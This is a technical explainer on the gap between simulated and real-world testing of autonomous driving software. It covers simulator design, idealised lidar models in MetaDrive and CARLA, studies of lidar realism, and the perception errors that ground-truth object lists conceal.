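# The Sim-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving Research: Simplified Sensing, Perfect Perception and Small Scenario Sets

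## How driving simulators work and what their results claim

In research on autonomous vehicles, a driving simulator is a program that simulates the road, the traffic and the car that the driving software controls. *A Survey of Simulators for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly half of the autonomous-driving methods in one leading journal in 2022 relied on simulators for verification. Simulation costs little, and researchers can repeat a crash as often as they like. On real roads, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, as *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out, and a software update can require new evidence.

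The drawback of simulation is the *sim-to-real gap*, or reality gap, which is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the matching real one. Its size depends on what the *testbed* (the simulator together with its sensor model, maps and scenarios) leaves out. A *scenario* is a road layout, its conditions and its road users, with their behaviour over a short time. Whether the gap matters depends on what the researchers conclude from the simulated test.

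### One turn of the loop

A simulated drive repeats the same few computations. A map supplies lanes, road edges and signals. A traffic model moves the other road users. A sensor model computes what the car's cameras or lidar (a laser rangefinder) would measure from the car's current position. Perception software turns those measurements into an *object list*, which gives the positions, sizes, speeds and classes of nearby road users. The *planner* uses the list to choose a path and a speed. A controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A vehicle model then computes how the car moves in response, which gives the simulator its next state.

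*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator from Waymo and Google DeepMind, reduces the simulation loop to three lines of code. `observe` extracts from the current state the information the driving policy is allowed to use. The policy returns an action, and `step` computes the next state. An episode has eighty steps of a tenth of a second each. Unlike a real car, the simulator has the exact state, which researchers call *ground truth*.

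The vehicle model can be very small. Many planning testbeds use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one. With position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$, acceleration $a$ and path curvature $\kappa$, it reads:

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = \kappa v,\qquad \dot v = a$$

Tyre slip, suspension and the delay between a command and the car's response have no place in these equations.

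Traffic models are often just as compact. The commonest is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule from 2000 that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\dot v = a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}b}}$$

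The first fraction brings the vehicle towards its desired speed $v_0$. The second makes it brake when the gap falls below $s^*$. This threshold is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a time headway $T$, and a term that grows as the vehicle closes in on the one ahead and depends on the comfortable braking rate $b$. The rule has no term for distraction, misjudgement or lane changes. The usual alternative is *log replay*, in which simulated road users repeat movements recorded on real streets and do not react to the tested car.

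### Where the driving system joins the loop

A testbed can hand over to the driving system at different points, and everything upstream of that point drops out of the test.

The most complete option is to simulate raw sensor data. CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a video-game engine, renders camera images and computes lidar and radar returns, and the driving software has to find the other road users in them. The test therefore includes perception but not physical sensing, so glare, dirt on the lens and stray returns occur only if somebody has modelled them.

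*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard set-up in which the driving policy receives 240 numbers, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 metres, on a scale from 0 to 1. The example on MetaDrive's *Observation* page has 259 numbers in all, with the other 19 covering the car's own steering, heading and speed, its distance to the road boundaries, and the next checkpoints on its route. The policy therefore never has to find a lane marking, work out where it is on a map, or tell a parked van from a hedge. It does have to infer where other vehicles are from the distances, unless the user switches on an option that adds their positions and headings.

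The third entry point is the finished object list. By default, HighwayEnv's *Observations* are a table with one row per vehicle and five columns: a flag for whether the row holds a vehicle, two coordinates and two velocity components. These values come directly from the simulator's state. Waymax supplies the position, heading, velocity and box size of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, plus the colours of traffic lights. This kind of input bypasses perception entirely, which removes errors such as missed pedestrians, phantom objects and late speed estimates. Fu and colleagues left out sensor simulation on purpose because they see modelling a driving policy as mainly a problem of behaviour.

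nuPlan, a planning benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, is a slightly different case. Its object lists come from real recordings, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, labelled afterwards with software that could use future frames as well as past ones and had no deadline to meet. The lists are not ground truth in the strict sense, but they are much cleaner than what a moving car could produce on the spot.

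Researchers simplify these simulators mainly to make them faster. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a reward, needs a huge number of trials. MetaDrive runs at about 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC, and Waymax runs 44,000 scenarios in under two minutes on a machine with eight graphics processors. Li, Peng and colleagues say they gave up photorealistic rendering because they wanted a platform for benchmarking reinforcement learning, particularly how well a policy handles unfamiliar roads. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it is a mistake to read the resulting success rate as a measure of how well a real car would drive.

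### Five current testbeds

A simulator's version can affect results, but it usually gets too little attention. HighwayEnv's *Release Notes* for July 2026 describe a bug in environments with several connected road segments. Vehicles failed to detect neighbours on the adjoining segment, so the simulated traffic crashed more often than it should have. The maintainers fixed the bug and gave ten environments new version numbers, including roundabout, merge and intersection. Crash rates from the old and new roundabout environments are therefore not comparable. CARLA has two lines in use, 0.9.16 on an older graphics engine and 0.10.0 on a newer one with remodelled vehicles, and a camera-based result from one may not hold in the other.

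| Testbed | What the driving system receives | Where the roads come from | How other traffic moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv 1.12.1 (August 2026) | Object list by default; grid, image or distance vector as options | Hand-coded layouts such as highway, merge, roundabout and intersection | IDM-type rules |
| MetaDrive 0.4.2.3 | 240 distances plus own state and route by default; camera or top-down view as options | Random assembly of road blocks, or import from Waymo and Argoverse recordings | IDM-type rules or log replay |
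| CARLA 0.9.16 (September 2025) and 0.10.0 (December 2024) | Rendered camera, lidar and radar data | Purpose-built towns; own maps in the OpenDRIVE format; OpenStreetMap | Built-in Traffic Manager and scripted scenarios |
| nuPlan, from Karnchanachari and colleagues | Labelled object tracks and a high-definition map | Maps of Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore | Log replay, or IDM for vehicles with pedestrians and cyclists on replay |
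| Waymax, from Fu and colleagues | Object states, traffic lights and road outlines | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Log replay, IDM along the recorded path, or the user's own model |

### Open loop and closed loop

The loop above is a *closed loop* because the car's actions change what it receives next. In an *open-loop* test, the car follows a recorded human drive whatever the planner proposes, and the score measures how close the proposals came to the human's path.

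The choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing can reverse a ranking. On nuPlan, where scores run from 0 to 1, Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a neural network that imitates human drivers, with a simple planner that follows the lane centre and sets its speed by the IDM rule. UrbanDriver scored 0.90 to the planner's 0.30 in open loop, but 0.68 to 0.73 in closed loop with replayed traffic and 0.67 to 0.76 with reactive traffic. In closed loop, a small error puts the car somewhere the human driver never was, and the next decision starts from there, so the network soon faces situations missing from its training data. Karnchanachari and colleagues add that the reactive traffic follows much the same IDM rule as the simple planner, which may have favoured it. This cannot fully explain the result, because the planner also led, by a smaller margin, with replayed traffic.

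Even in a closed-loop simulation, other vehicles may simply replay their recorded movements without reacting to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, a replayed vehicle behind will hit it.

### The reality gap and tests with a real car

The phrase "reality gap" goes back to evolutionary robotics in the 1990s, where researchers evolved robot controllers in simulation and then loaded them onto real robots. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated Khepera around obstacles or towards a lamp. The Khepera is a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They ran the simulation without noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. How well the behaviour carried over to the real robot depended on the noise level, and the measured level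 gave very good matches. They judged the matches by eye, and they conceded that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than most robots. They were responding to a warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had written that sensors "simply do not return clean accurate readings". The same objection applies to a vector of 240 exact distances.

Some tests combine real and simulated parts, which places them between pure simulation and driving on the open road. In a *software-in-the-loop* test, the driving software is real, while the sensors, car and surroundings are simulated. In a *vehicle-in-the-loop* test, a physical car drives, but its software receives simulated sensor data. In a *mixed reality* test, the car drives using real sensor data to which the testers add virtual objects.

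Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built all three around a model car on an indoor track. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, motion-capture cameras tracked the car and sent its position to a simulator, which rendered the view from that position and passed the image to the driving software. In the mixed-reality runs, the simulator rendered only the virtual obstacle. The team overlaid the obstacle on the real camera image and, for the depth sensor, kept the nearer of the real and virtual readings at each pixel.

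In their 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues divide a test set-up into six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the scenario, other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer with its control software. They warn that a label such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" does not specify which components are real and which are simulated.

### Three claims a result can support

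The most modest claim is that algorithm A beats algorithm B in this simulator. This claim doesn't depend on the sim-to-real gap, only on testing A and B under the same conditions with enough repetitions. But it applies only to the traffic model used in the test. Fu and colleagues trained a driving agent by reinforcement learning among IDM vehicles, which brake to avoid it. It collided in 6.5% of episodes in that traffic and in about 25% against log replay. Some of the extra collisions are artefacts, because replayed cars don't brake for the agent. Yet an agent trained against replay collided in only 8.7% of episodes in the same test, so most of the difference comes from the training. Fu and colleagues suspect that the first agent had learned to exploit the way IDM vehicles brake for it. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) put a learned traffic model into nuPlan, ran 14 planners against it,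 and concluded that simple IDM traffic can hide a planner's deficiencies and bias the rankings.

A stronger claim is that the system handles this kind of situation. This requires the simulated pass-or-fail result to match the real one. *False confidence* means the system passes in simulation but the real car fails. A *false alarm* is the reverse, and it sends engineers looking for faults that exist only in the simulator.

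The model-car experiment produced both false confidence and a false alarm on the same stretch of track, which had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The false confidence came from a modular system, with separate perception, planning and control. It passed all eight simulated runs but failed four of eight on the real track, twice by hitting an obstacle and twice by leaving the road. The researchers traced the discrepancy to perception, which had ideal input in the simulator. The false alarm came from an end-to-end system, a single neural network that maps camera images to driving commands. It left the road in all five simulated runs and in none of the five real ones. The network had learned from real camera images, but the simulator fed it rendered ones. The samples are small. By a Fisher exact test, a difference at least as large as the first would occur by chance about 8%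 of the time, and one as large as the second less than 1%. The two errors were in opposite directions, so no fixed safety margin applied to the simulator's results would have corrected both.

A result about "this kind of situation" may also cover fewer situations than it appears to. Li, Peng and colleagues found that agents trained on more machine-generated roads did better on new generated roads, but no better on roads from Waymo's recordings. Both tests ran inside MetaDrive with the same clean distance readings, so the shortfall appeared without any real sensor or vehicle being involved.

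The most ambitious claim is that the system is safe on roads. In symbols, the chance of failure over some stretch of ordinary driving is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_s p(s)\,P(\text{failure}\mid s)$$

where $s$ runs over every scenario the road can produce and $p(s)$ is how often it produces it. A simulator experiment estimates $P(\text{failure}\mid s)$, for the scenarios somebody chose to include and subject to the errors above. It does not supply the frequencies, and it is silent on whatever is missing from the set. Even nuPlan, with 1,282 hours of driving, leaves out heavy rain and night, because the labelling software would have performed worse on them. Fu and colleagues do not make the road-safety claim for Waymax. They write that the same level of safety is hard to guarantee in the real world, and they count this as an important limitation of any framework that relies on simulation,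 their own included.

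## Single-channel lidar compared with real lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to reflect back, so an echo that arrives after 333 nanoseconds comes from an object 50 metres away. Car lidars usually stack dozens of lasers at different vertical angles to build a three-dimensional picture. A *single-channel lidar* measures distances in one plane only. Real ones suit robots that drive on flat warehouse floors. MetaDrive's 240 distances imitate such a sensor without its physics, and MetaDrive's developers use them in almost all their reinforcement learning experiments.

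### How MetaDrive produces its readings

At each step, MetaDrive draws 240 straight lines outward from the car, 1.5 degrees apart. The physics engine already stores the shape and position of every object, which it uses to detect collisions. For each line, the engine finds the distance to the first object the line meets and divides it by the 50-metre range, so a van 20 metres away gives a reading of 0.4. A line that meets nothing gives 1. The reading doesn't depend on what the van is made of, whether it is wet or the angle at which the line strikes it.

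The single-channel lidar also ignores much of the scene. MetaUrban, a simulator of city pavements that reuses MetaDrive's code, has the same three ray-based detectors. According to MetaUrban's *Sensors*, the lidar detects moving objects, a side detector finds pavements and solid lines, and a lane-line detector finds lane markings. The lidar therefore never registers the road surface as an obstacle.

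MetaUrban's *Configuration* lists zero lasers for the side and lane-line detectors by default, which switches them off. The default lidar has 240 lasers, Gaussian noise of 0.0 and a dropout probability of 0.0. Li and colleagues made the noise adjustable, but a policy trained with the defaults receives exact distances with no missing readings.

### Gaps between the rays

Neighbouring rays spread apart as they travel. At distance $r$ the gap between them is about $r\,\Delta\theta$, with the angle $\Delta\theta$ in radians, which comes to 1.3 metres at 50 metres. A ray is certain to land on an object only if the object is at least as wide as the gap. A pedestrian half a metre wide meets this condition only within about 19 metres. At 50 metres the chance that a ray lands on the pedestrian is 38% on any one step, so the pedestrian appears in some readings and not in others as the car moves.

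The flicker matters at high speed because a car braking at 7 m/s² from 80 km/h, the maximum speed in MetaDrive's reward formula, needs 35 metres to stop. At that distance, a ray hits the pedestrian on only 55% of steps. A policy with no memory of earlier readings would have to decide whether to brake from the current reading alone.

Many studies use fewer rays than the default. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, use 120. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), which calls MetaDrive the most popular benchmark in its field, uses 30. The consequences follow from the same formula, assuming the rays cover a full circle:

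| Rays | Angle between rays | Gap at 50 m | Pedestrian (0.5 m) certain to be hit within | Car (1.8 m) certain to be hit within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1.5° | 1.3 m | 19 m | full 50 m range |
| 120 | 3° | 2.6 m | 9.5 m | 34 m |
| 30 | 12° | 10.5 m | 2.4 m | 8.6 m |

With 240 rays, the simulated sensor is adequate for detecting cars but poor for pedestrians. With 30, it can miss a car seen from behind at 10 metres because the car fits between two rays. The simple sensor can therefore be harder to use than a real lidar. It measures distances perfectly, but its coverage can be far worse than that of any lidar a company would put on a road vehicle.

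### Above and below the plane

A further weakness of a real single-channel lidar is that its plane tilts with the car. Suppose the sensor sits 0.8 metres above a flat road. If the car pitches forward by one degree under braking, the plane meets the road $0.8/\tan 1^\circ \approx 46$ metres ahead, and the sensor measures what looks like a wall across all lanes. If the nose rises by one degree, the plane is 1.67 metres high 50 metres ahead and passes over the roof of an ordinary saloon car. Slopes have the same effect without any pitching. Where a level road begins to climb at 2%, the plane strikes the surface 40 metres into the climb.

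A single-channel lidar can't detect objects entirely above or below its scan plane, even on a flat road. A kerb, a shed tyre tread or a fallen exhaust pipe lies below the plane. A ladder sticking out from the back of a van may lie above it, so the sensor measures the distance to the van's doors and the car has less room than the reading suggests. The plane can also pass under the bed of a high lorry trailer, so that the sensor measures the distance to the rear axle instead.

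MetaDrive's rays ignore the road, so a slope never appears as a false wall in training. The policy also receives its distance to the road edges directly as a number, so it doesn't need to detect kerbs. Because training never requires the policy to distinguish a slope from an obstacle, its success rate doesn't measure whether it could.

### What happens to a real pulse

A multi-channel lidar also covers the vertical direction. Researchers at Waabi, a self-driving company, used three spinning lidars with 128 beams each. In *Supplementary Material for Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues report that the long-range unit has a horizontal step of about 0.2 degrees and a vertical field of about 40 degrees. With 128 beams, that step gives about 230,000 pulse directions per turn. If the beams were evenly spaced, about 18 pulses would hit a pedestrian 50 metres away, compared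 with at most one ray from MetaDrive's sensor.

Not every pulse comes back. In the main paper, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, describe the strength of the returning signal with the lidar range equation:

$$P_r=\frac{P_t\,D_r^2\,\eta_{atm}\,\eta_{sys}\,\sigma}{4\pi R^4\beta_t^2}$$

Here $P_t$ is the transmitted power, $P_r$ the received power, $D_r$ the diameter of the receiver's opening, $\beta_t$ the angular width of the beam and $R$ the distance. The two $\eta$ factors are the fractions of light that pass through the air and the sensor's optics. The cross-section $\sigma$ depends on the target's size, its reflectivity and the angle at which the beam strikes it.

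The fourth power of distance looks drastic, but it applies in full only to targets smaller than the beam. A beam widens as it travels, so a large surface reflects from an ever larger spot. For a matt surface that fills the beam, with reflectivity $\rho$ and an angle $\alpha$ between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface, the cross-section is $\sigma=\pi\rho R^2\beta_t^2\cos\alpha$. Substituting it gives

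$$P_r=\frac{P_t\,D_r^2\,\eta_{atm}\,\eta_{sys}\,\rho\cos\alpha}{4R^2}$$

The sensor registers a return only if this power stands out against sunlight and other background light. Ignoring losses in the air, a lidar that can just detect a surface with 80% reflectivity at 200 metres can detect one with 5% reflectivity only up to 50 metres. Glossy car paint can be harder to detect than a dark matt surface, because at a shallow angle it reflects most of the light away from the sensor.

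*Ray drop* occurs when a lidar pulse hits an object but produces no measurement. In MetaDrive, a reading of 1 always means that the way is clear for 50 metres, whereas a missing return on a real lidar can mean either an empty road or a black car. A policy that has learned to treat missing returns as free space will therefore fail on the objects that lidar detects least reliably.

In *LiDARsim*, Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) at Uber's self-driving unit made an early attempt to simulate ray drop from data. They found that a real lidar returned about 10% fewer points overall than ideal ray casting, with a much larger shortfall on some vehicles. They trained a neural network on real scans to predict whether each pulse would return, using observable factors that might affect the result. LiDARsim cast its rays at surfaces reconstructed from recorded drives, which carry information about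 reflectivity that hand-drawn models lack.

Other pulses produce extra or misplaced points. A pulse can pass partly through a hedge or a window and reflect from two surfaces, producing two points. It can also bounce between a lorry and the road and arrive late, creating a phantom point behind the lorry. Because the beam has width, it can hit the edge of one object and part of another. Very reflective surfaces such as road signs send back so much light that it spills into neighbouring detectors.

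Droplets in rain and fog absorb and scatter a lidar's light, so distant objects fade. They also reflect some of it straight back, which creates points in empty air. Spray from a lorry's wheels does the same in a patch that moves with the lorry. According to *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2024), rain, fog, dust and occasional hardware faults can produce scattered noise points and unusual intensity values. With 128 beams, software can compare a stray point with its neighbours and discard it. But if a single-channel lidar keeps only the nearest obstacle in each direction, one droplet five metres ahead would turn a reading of 1 into 0.1.

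A spinning lidar takes about a tenth of a second to complete a turn. Another vehicle travelling at 30 m/s moves three metres in that time. It therefore looks stretched or compressed, depending on its direction of travel relative to the spinning beam, and appears in a slightly wrong place. Software can correct for its own car's movement because the car measures it. It cannot do so for other vehicles until it has detected them and estimated their speeds.

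### CARLA's lidar

CARLA simulates some of this physics. Its *Sensors reference* describes a rotating lidar that by default has 32 channels, covering 10 degrees above the horizontal to 30 degrees below, and has settings for ray drop and distance noise.

CARLA's default lidar produces 56,000 points a second at ten turns a second, or 175 points per channel per turn. Neighbouring points in a channel are therefore 2.1 degrees apart, coarser than MetaDrive's 1.5. CARLA then discards 45% of the points at random. The range is 10 metres, less than the stopping distance of a car at 50 km/h, and the distance measurements have no noise. A researcher who wants to imitate a road-going lidar has to change nearly all of these values, so a paper that says only "we used CARLA's lidar" leaves out most of what the reader needs to judge how realistic the sensor was.

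CARLA computes intensity from distance alone, as $I=e^{-ad}$ with a default attenuation $a$ of 0.004 per metre. A second type of drop-off removes some points whose intensity is below 0.8. With the default attenuation, intensity falls to 0.8 at 56 metres, which is beyond the default range, so this drop-off never acts. If the range is extended to 100 metres, it removes about 6% of the points at that distance, whether they come from a white wall or a black car.

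| | MetaDrive, default | CARLA, default | Real long-range lidar used by Manivasagam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 1 | 32 | 128 |
| Horizontal step | 1.5° | 2.1° | about 0.2° |
| Range | 50 m | 10 m | up to 200 m |
| Returns per pulse | 1 | 1 | up to 2 |
| Cause of ray drop | none | chance and distance | distance, material, angle, air |
| Time per turn | instant | instant | about 0.1 s |

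Random ray drop understates the safety risk of lidar missing a whole car. If 20 pulses strike a car and each has an independent 45% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all of them is about one in nine million. On a real road, the paint and angle that cause one pulse to be lost tend to affect nearby pulses too, so a car can lose most of its returns at once, even if the overall share of lost points is the same.

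The share of missing lidar returns varies even between sensors on the same vehicle. Manivasagam and colleagues compared real lidar with an ideal ray-casting simulator and found that 4% of the simulated points from the long-range lidar had no real counterpart. The figures for the two side lidars were 21% and 25%. Some of those points come from errors in the simulated surroundings, but a single random drop rate cannot reproduce the differences between sensors.

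CARLA also keeps the scene still during each lidar measurement, so all points reflect the same "static picture", according to its documentation. A user can work around this by running the simulator at, say, 100 steps a second and joining ten partial turns into one, but this takes ten times as many simulation steps. Multi-channel lidar models in other simulators can also leave out physical effects. IAMAI Simulations' *Lidar sensor* gives an example configuration with 16 channels and calls the model an "ideal sensor" that does not simulate intensity.

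### Which effects change the driving

In 2023, the Waabi team used what they call paired scenarios to test which physical effects matter to a driving system. They recorded twenty 20-second clips on US-101, a highway in California, and built a digital copy of each clip with the same road, vehicles and movements. A simulated lidar then scanned the copy from the same positions as the real lidar. The same driving software ran on both sets of data, so any difference in its output came from the lidar data.

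Manivasagam and colleagues measured how simulated and real lidar differ in their effects on object detection and planning. For detection agreement, they treated the objects detected in the real data as correct and scored the objects detected in the simulated data against them, with 1 as a perfect match. Plan discrepancy is the distance between the car's planned positions five seconds ahead when the planning is based on real and on simulated data. To isolate an effect, the team either switched it off in the simulator or copied it from the real recording. Copying gives an upper limit because it shows what a perfect model of that effect would achieve.

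| Simulated lidar | Detection agreement | Plan discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Base simulator: ray casting with movement during each turn | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| Other vehicles frozen during each turn | 0.49 | 4.62 m |
| Lasers evenly spaced instead of calibrated | 0.73 | 3.35 m |
| Purchased 3D models instead of vehicles rebuilt from scans | 0.68 | 3.41 m |
| Base plus real ray drop | 0.75 | 3.30 m |
| Base plus real multiple echoes | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
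| Base plus other stray points | 0.81 | 3.21 m |
| Base with real distances where both lidars have a point | 0.88 | 1.80 m |
| Base with real distances and real ray drop | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

Movement during the turn had the largest effect of any feature the team switched off, and it is the one that CARLA's static picture omits. Shifts in the detected positions may explain part of the drop in agreement. The score counts two detections as the same only if their boxes overlap by at least 70%, measured as shared area over combined area. If a 4.5-metre car appears 1.5 metres further along the road, its two boxes overlap by only 50%, so the score counts a mismatch even though the software found the car both times. But the plans also differed more, so the effect was not limited to the scoring. Freezing the lidar's own vehicle made almost no difference, probably because the software receives data already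 corrected for that vehicle's movement.

Copying the real ray drop on its own made the match slightly worse, but combined with correct distances, it halved the remaining plan discrepancy, from 1.80 to 0.92 metres. In the supplementary figures, with both ray drop and stray points copied from the recording, the simulated lidar had points in exactly the same directions as the real one. The distances were still off by a median of 9 to 21 centimetres, depending on the lidar, and the plan discrepancy was still 3.22 metres. At least for this software, a simulator therefore gains little from modelling ray drop if it gets shapes and materials wrong.

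Multiple echoes made up only about 5% of the points, but adding them cut the plan discrepancy by half a metre. Adding stray points made the software's results for distant vehicles agree better between real and simulated data, but did not change the plans. Better agreement in perception evidently does not guarantee better agreement in driving, and a common validation method misses this. Researchers often run a detector on real and simulated data and compare its average precision, a summary score for detection. The real and simulated scores differed by 0.047 for the base simulator and by 0.056 for the version with echoes and stray points, so the base simulator appeared more realistic. Yet the other version matched the real detections better and had the smaller plan discrepancy. This can happen because two runs with the same average precision can make different mistakes.

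The study's measure of plan discrepancy does not distinguish a car drifting into the next lane from one arriving a tenth of a second late at 30 m/s, since either could produce a discrepancy of 3.2 metres. The tests were open loop, so they cannot show whether the differences would have grown or caused a crash. The twenty highway clips also provide little evidence about pedestrians, junctions or heavy rain.

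The base simulator already reached a detection agreement of 0.95 for objects within 40 metres, against 0.35 for those beyond 150 metres. Most of MetaDrive's 50-metre range falls within 40 metres, so this finding supports its use of simple ray casting. It does not support using a single plane, because the Waabi simulator cast rays for three 128-beam lidars.

### Adding noise to the simple sensor

Keswani and Bhattacharyya ran a simpler experiment, which keeps MetaDrive's distance vector but adds noise to it. They trained agents on scenarios from Waymo's recordings with exact lidar readings, then added Gaussian noise to the readings in 500 test scenarios per noise level. One agent used Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm designed to increase reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. In this experiment, the cost rises by two for a collision or for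 leaving the road. The CPO agent's average cost was about 2 without noise and more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels.

A second version of CPO also received a small network's estimate of how soon the next violation would occur. Its cost stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. Without noise, the two versions had much closer costs, 2.00 and 1.52, and plain CPO reached its destination in 88% of scenarios, compared with 82% for the second version. Selecting an agent by its success rate without noise would therefore have favored plain CPO, even though it became much less safe when noise was added.

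On MetaDrive's scale, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to half a metre, and 0.1 to five metres. The first is pessimistic for a car lidar on an ordinary surface, and the second is far outside normal operation. Independent noise on each ray is also very different from the effect of a black car missing from the readings or a patch of spray. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they tested only Gaussian noise and that more realistic corruptions remain to be tried. The experiment shows that a policy can depend heavily on exact readings, but we cannot use it to predict how often such a policy would fail with a real lidar.

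The test also doesn't show how much training with noise could reduce the damage, because the agents had not encountered the noise before. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey's remedy was to simulate the noise measured on the real robot. Here, that would mean training with ray drop and distance errors measured on an actual lidar, including how both cluster on particular objects.

### The case for the simple sensor

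Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained each agent for 3.84 million steps, which took 12 to 20 hours on a shared GPU. Each step represents a tenth of a second, so each agent trained on more than 100 hours of driving. They compared ten versions of their algorithms on two datasets. Replacing the 120 rays with one real lidar's pulse pattern would multiply the number of ray casts by about 1,900, and the agent would also need a network that can find objects in the resulting points. Few university groups could repeat such an experiment often enough to tell a better algorithm from a lucky run.

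Leaving out noise can also be a deliberate way to locate faults. The Japanese company TIER IV maintains a scenario-testing framework for self-driving software. Its *Simple sensor simulator* explains that the simulator omits noise because the framework tests planners and controllers, not perception. If the simulated vehicle hits a parked car that the sensor measured perfectly, the fault lies in planning or control. With a noisy sensor, engineers would first have to rule out perception.

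Single-channel lidar also helps researchers compare methods on equal terms. *LIDAR-AD* (July 2026) is named after an abbreviation of its algorithm, not the sensor, but it does use MetaDrive's lidar-like readings. Every learning method in its comparison gets the same observations, actions, reward and evaluation budget, so differences in their scores reflect the methods rather than the quality of an object detector. This does not apply to the rule-based baseline in the same comparison.

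These arguments support ranking algorithms on clean readings, but the CPO result suggests that the winner may not stay ahead with a real sensor. A few runs with dropped rays, clustered on whole objects, would take little effort and would show whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, the case for the winning algorithm is stronger, although the test would still leave out kerbs, slopes and overhanging loads.

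A policy trained with the simple sensor would not have to run on raw lidar. A real car could scan with 128 beams, remove the road surface and the raindrops in software, and give the policy only the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 240 directions. This is a sensible design, and it answers the objection about tilting planes. But the 240 numbers would then be the output of a perception system, and setting MetaDrive's noise to zero means assuming that this system never makes a mistake.

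## What is hidden when perception is assumed to be perfect

Many planning tests skip the sensor and give the planner the ground-truth object list. Software that forecasts how other road users will move is tested in a similar way. In their survey of such forecasting, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) write that benchmarks usually assume noise-free perception and score the forecasts in isolation. On a real car, mistakes in the object list carry over into the forecasts and then into the plan.

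### Errors that a ground-truth list removes

Real perception software can miss road users or report ones that don't exist. It gives each detection a confidence score and passes on only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more phantom objects but also discards more real ones. A planner given a ground-truth object list can brake hard for anything in its path without ever braking for a phantom. On a real road, the same rule makes the car brake hard for phantoms too, which is dangerous if a lorry is close behind.

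Pedestrians are harder to detect than vehicles. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, a study from Toyota's North American research arm and the University of North Texas, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) replayed a five-camera recording through a detector from Autoware, an open-source driving system. Even after they adapted the detector to the car's cameras, its average precision was 0.48 for vehicles and 0.27 for pedestrians, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pedestrian figure is less certain because the recording had only 293 labelled pedestrian boxes.

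The software may get an object's position wrong even when it detects the object. Another detector in the study placed vehicles within 10 metres at a median of 92% of their true distance, so a car 10 metres away would typically appear to be 9.2 metres away.

Speed is harder still for a camera system, which has to infer it from changes in position. If the position errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and are independent from one frame to the next, the speed computed from two frames $\Delta t$ apart has an error of

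$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\Delta t}$$

When speed is calculated from successive positions, position errors of 10 centimetres produce speed errors of about 0.28 m/s for frames half a second apart and 1.4 m/s for frames a tenth of a second apart. Tracking software reduces these errors but may not eliminate them. Zhu and colleagues trained a detector on frames half a second apart, then ran it on camera footage at ten frames a second. It estimated a median speed of 0.41 m/s for parked vehicles. Updating the detector's memory every half second removed the false motion.

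Such errors affect a planner that follows the IDM rule, because its desired gap depends on the closing speed. If a car travelling at 15 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s², overestimates the speed of the vehicle ahead by 1 m/s, its desired gap shrinks by about 6 metres.

A real object list is also out of date by the time the planner receives it. At 50 km/h, a car moves 2.8 metres during a processing delay of 0.2 seconds. If an oncoming car is travelling at the same speed, the gap between them closes by 5.6 metres. Many simulators omit this delay, so the planner receives an up-to-date list.

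The list of road users that a simulator gives the planner may include some that no sensor on the car could detect. Suppose a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van at 1.4 m/s and becomes visible one metre from the path of a car doing 50 km/h. The car covers about 10 metres before the pedestrian reaches its path, but it needs 14 metres to stop at 7 m/s², even with no reaction time. A planner whose list already contains the pedestrian behind the van can start slowing down seconds earlier. It therefore never has to learn the human habit of slowing down beside parked vans in case somebody steps out.

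The simulator usually supplies the car's own position too. A real car has to estimate it, often by matching sensor data to a map made earlier. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber's test cars in 2018 did this mainly with lidar and used GPS only to establish their position when the automated system was switched on. Unlike a missed object, an error in the car's own position affects the whole scene. If the car is half a metre further left than it calculates, a planner that aims for the middle of the lane will drive half a metre left of it. A one-degree heading error shifts an object 50 metres ahead by 0.9 metres to the side, which can put a parked car in the traffic lane on the planner's map.

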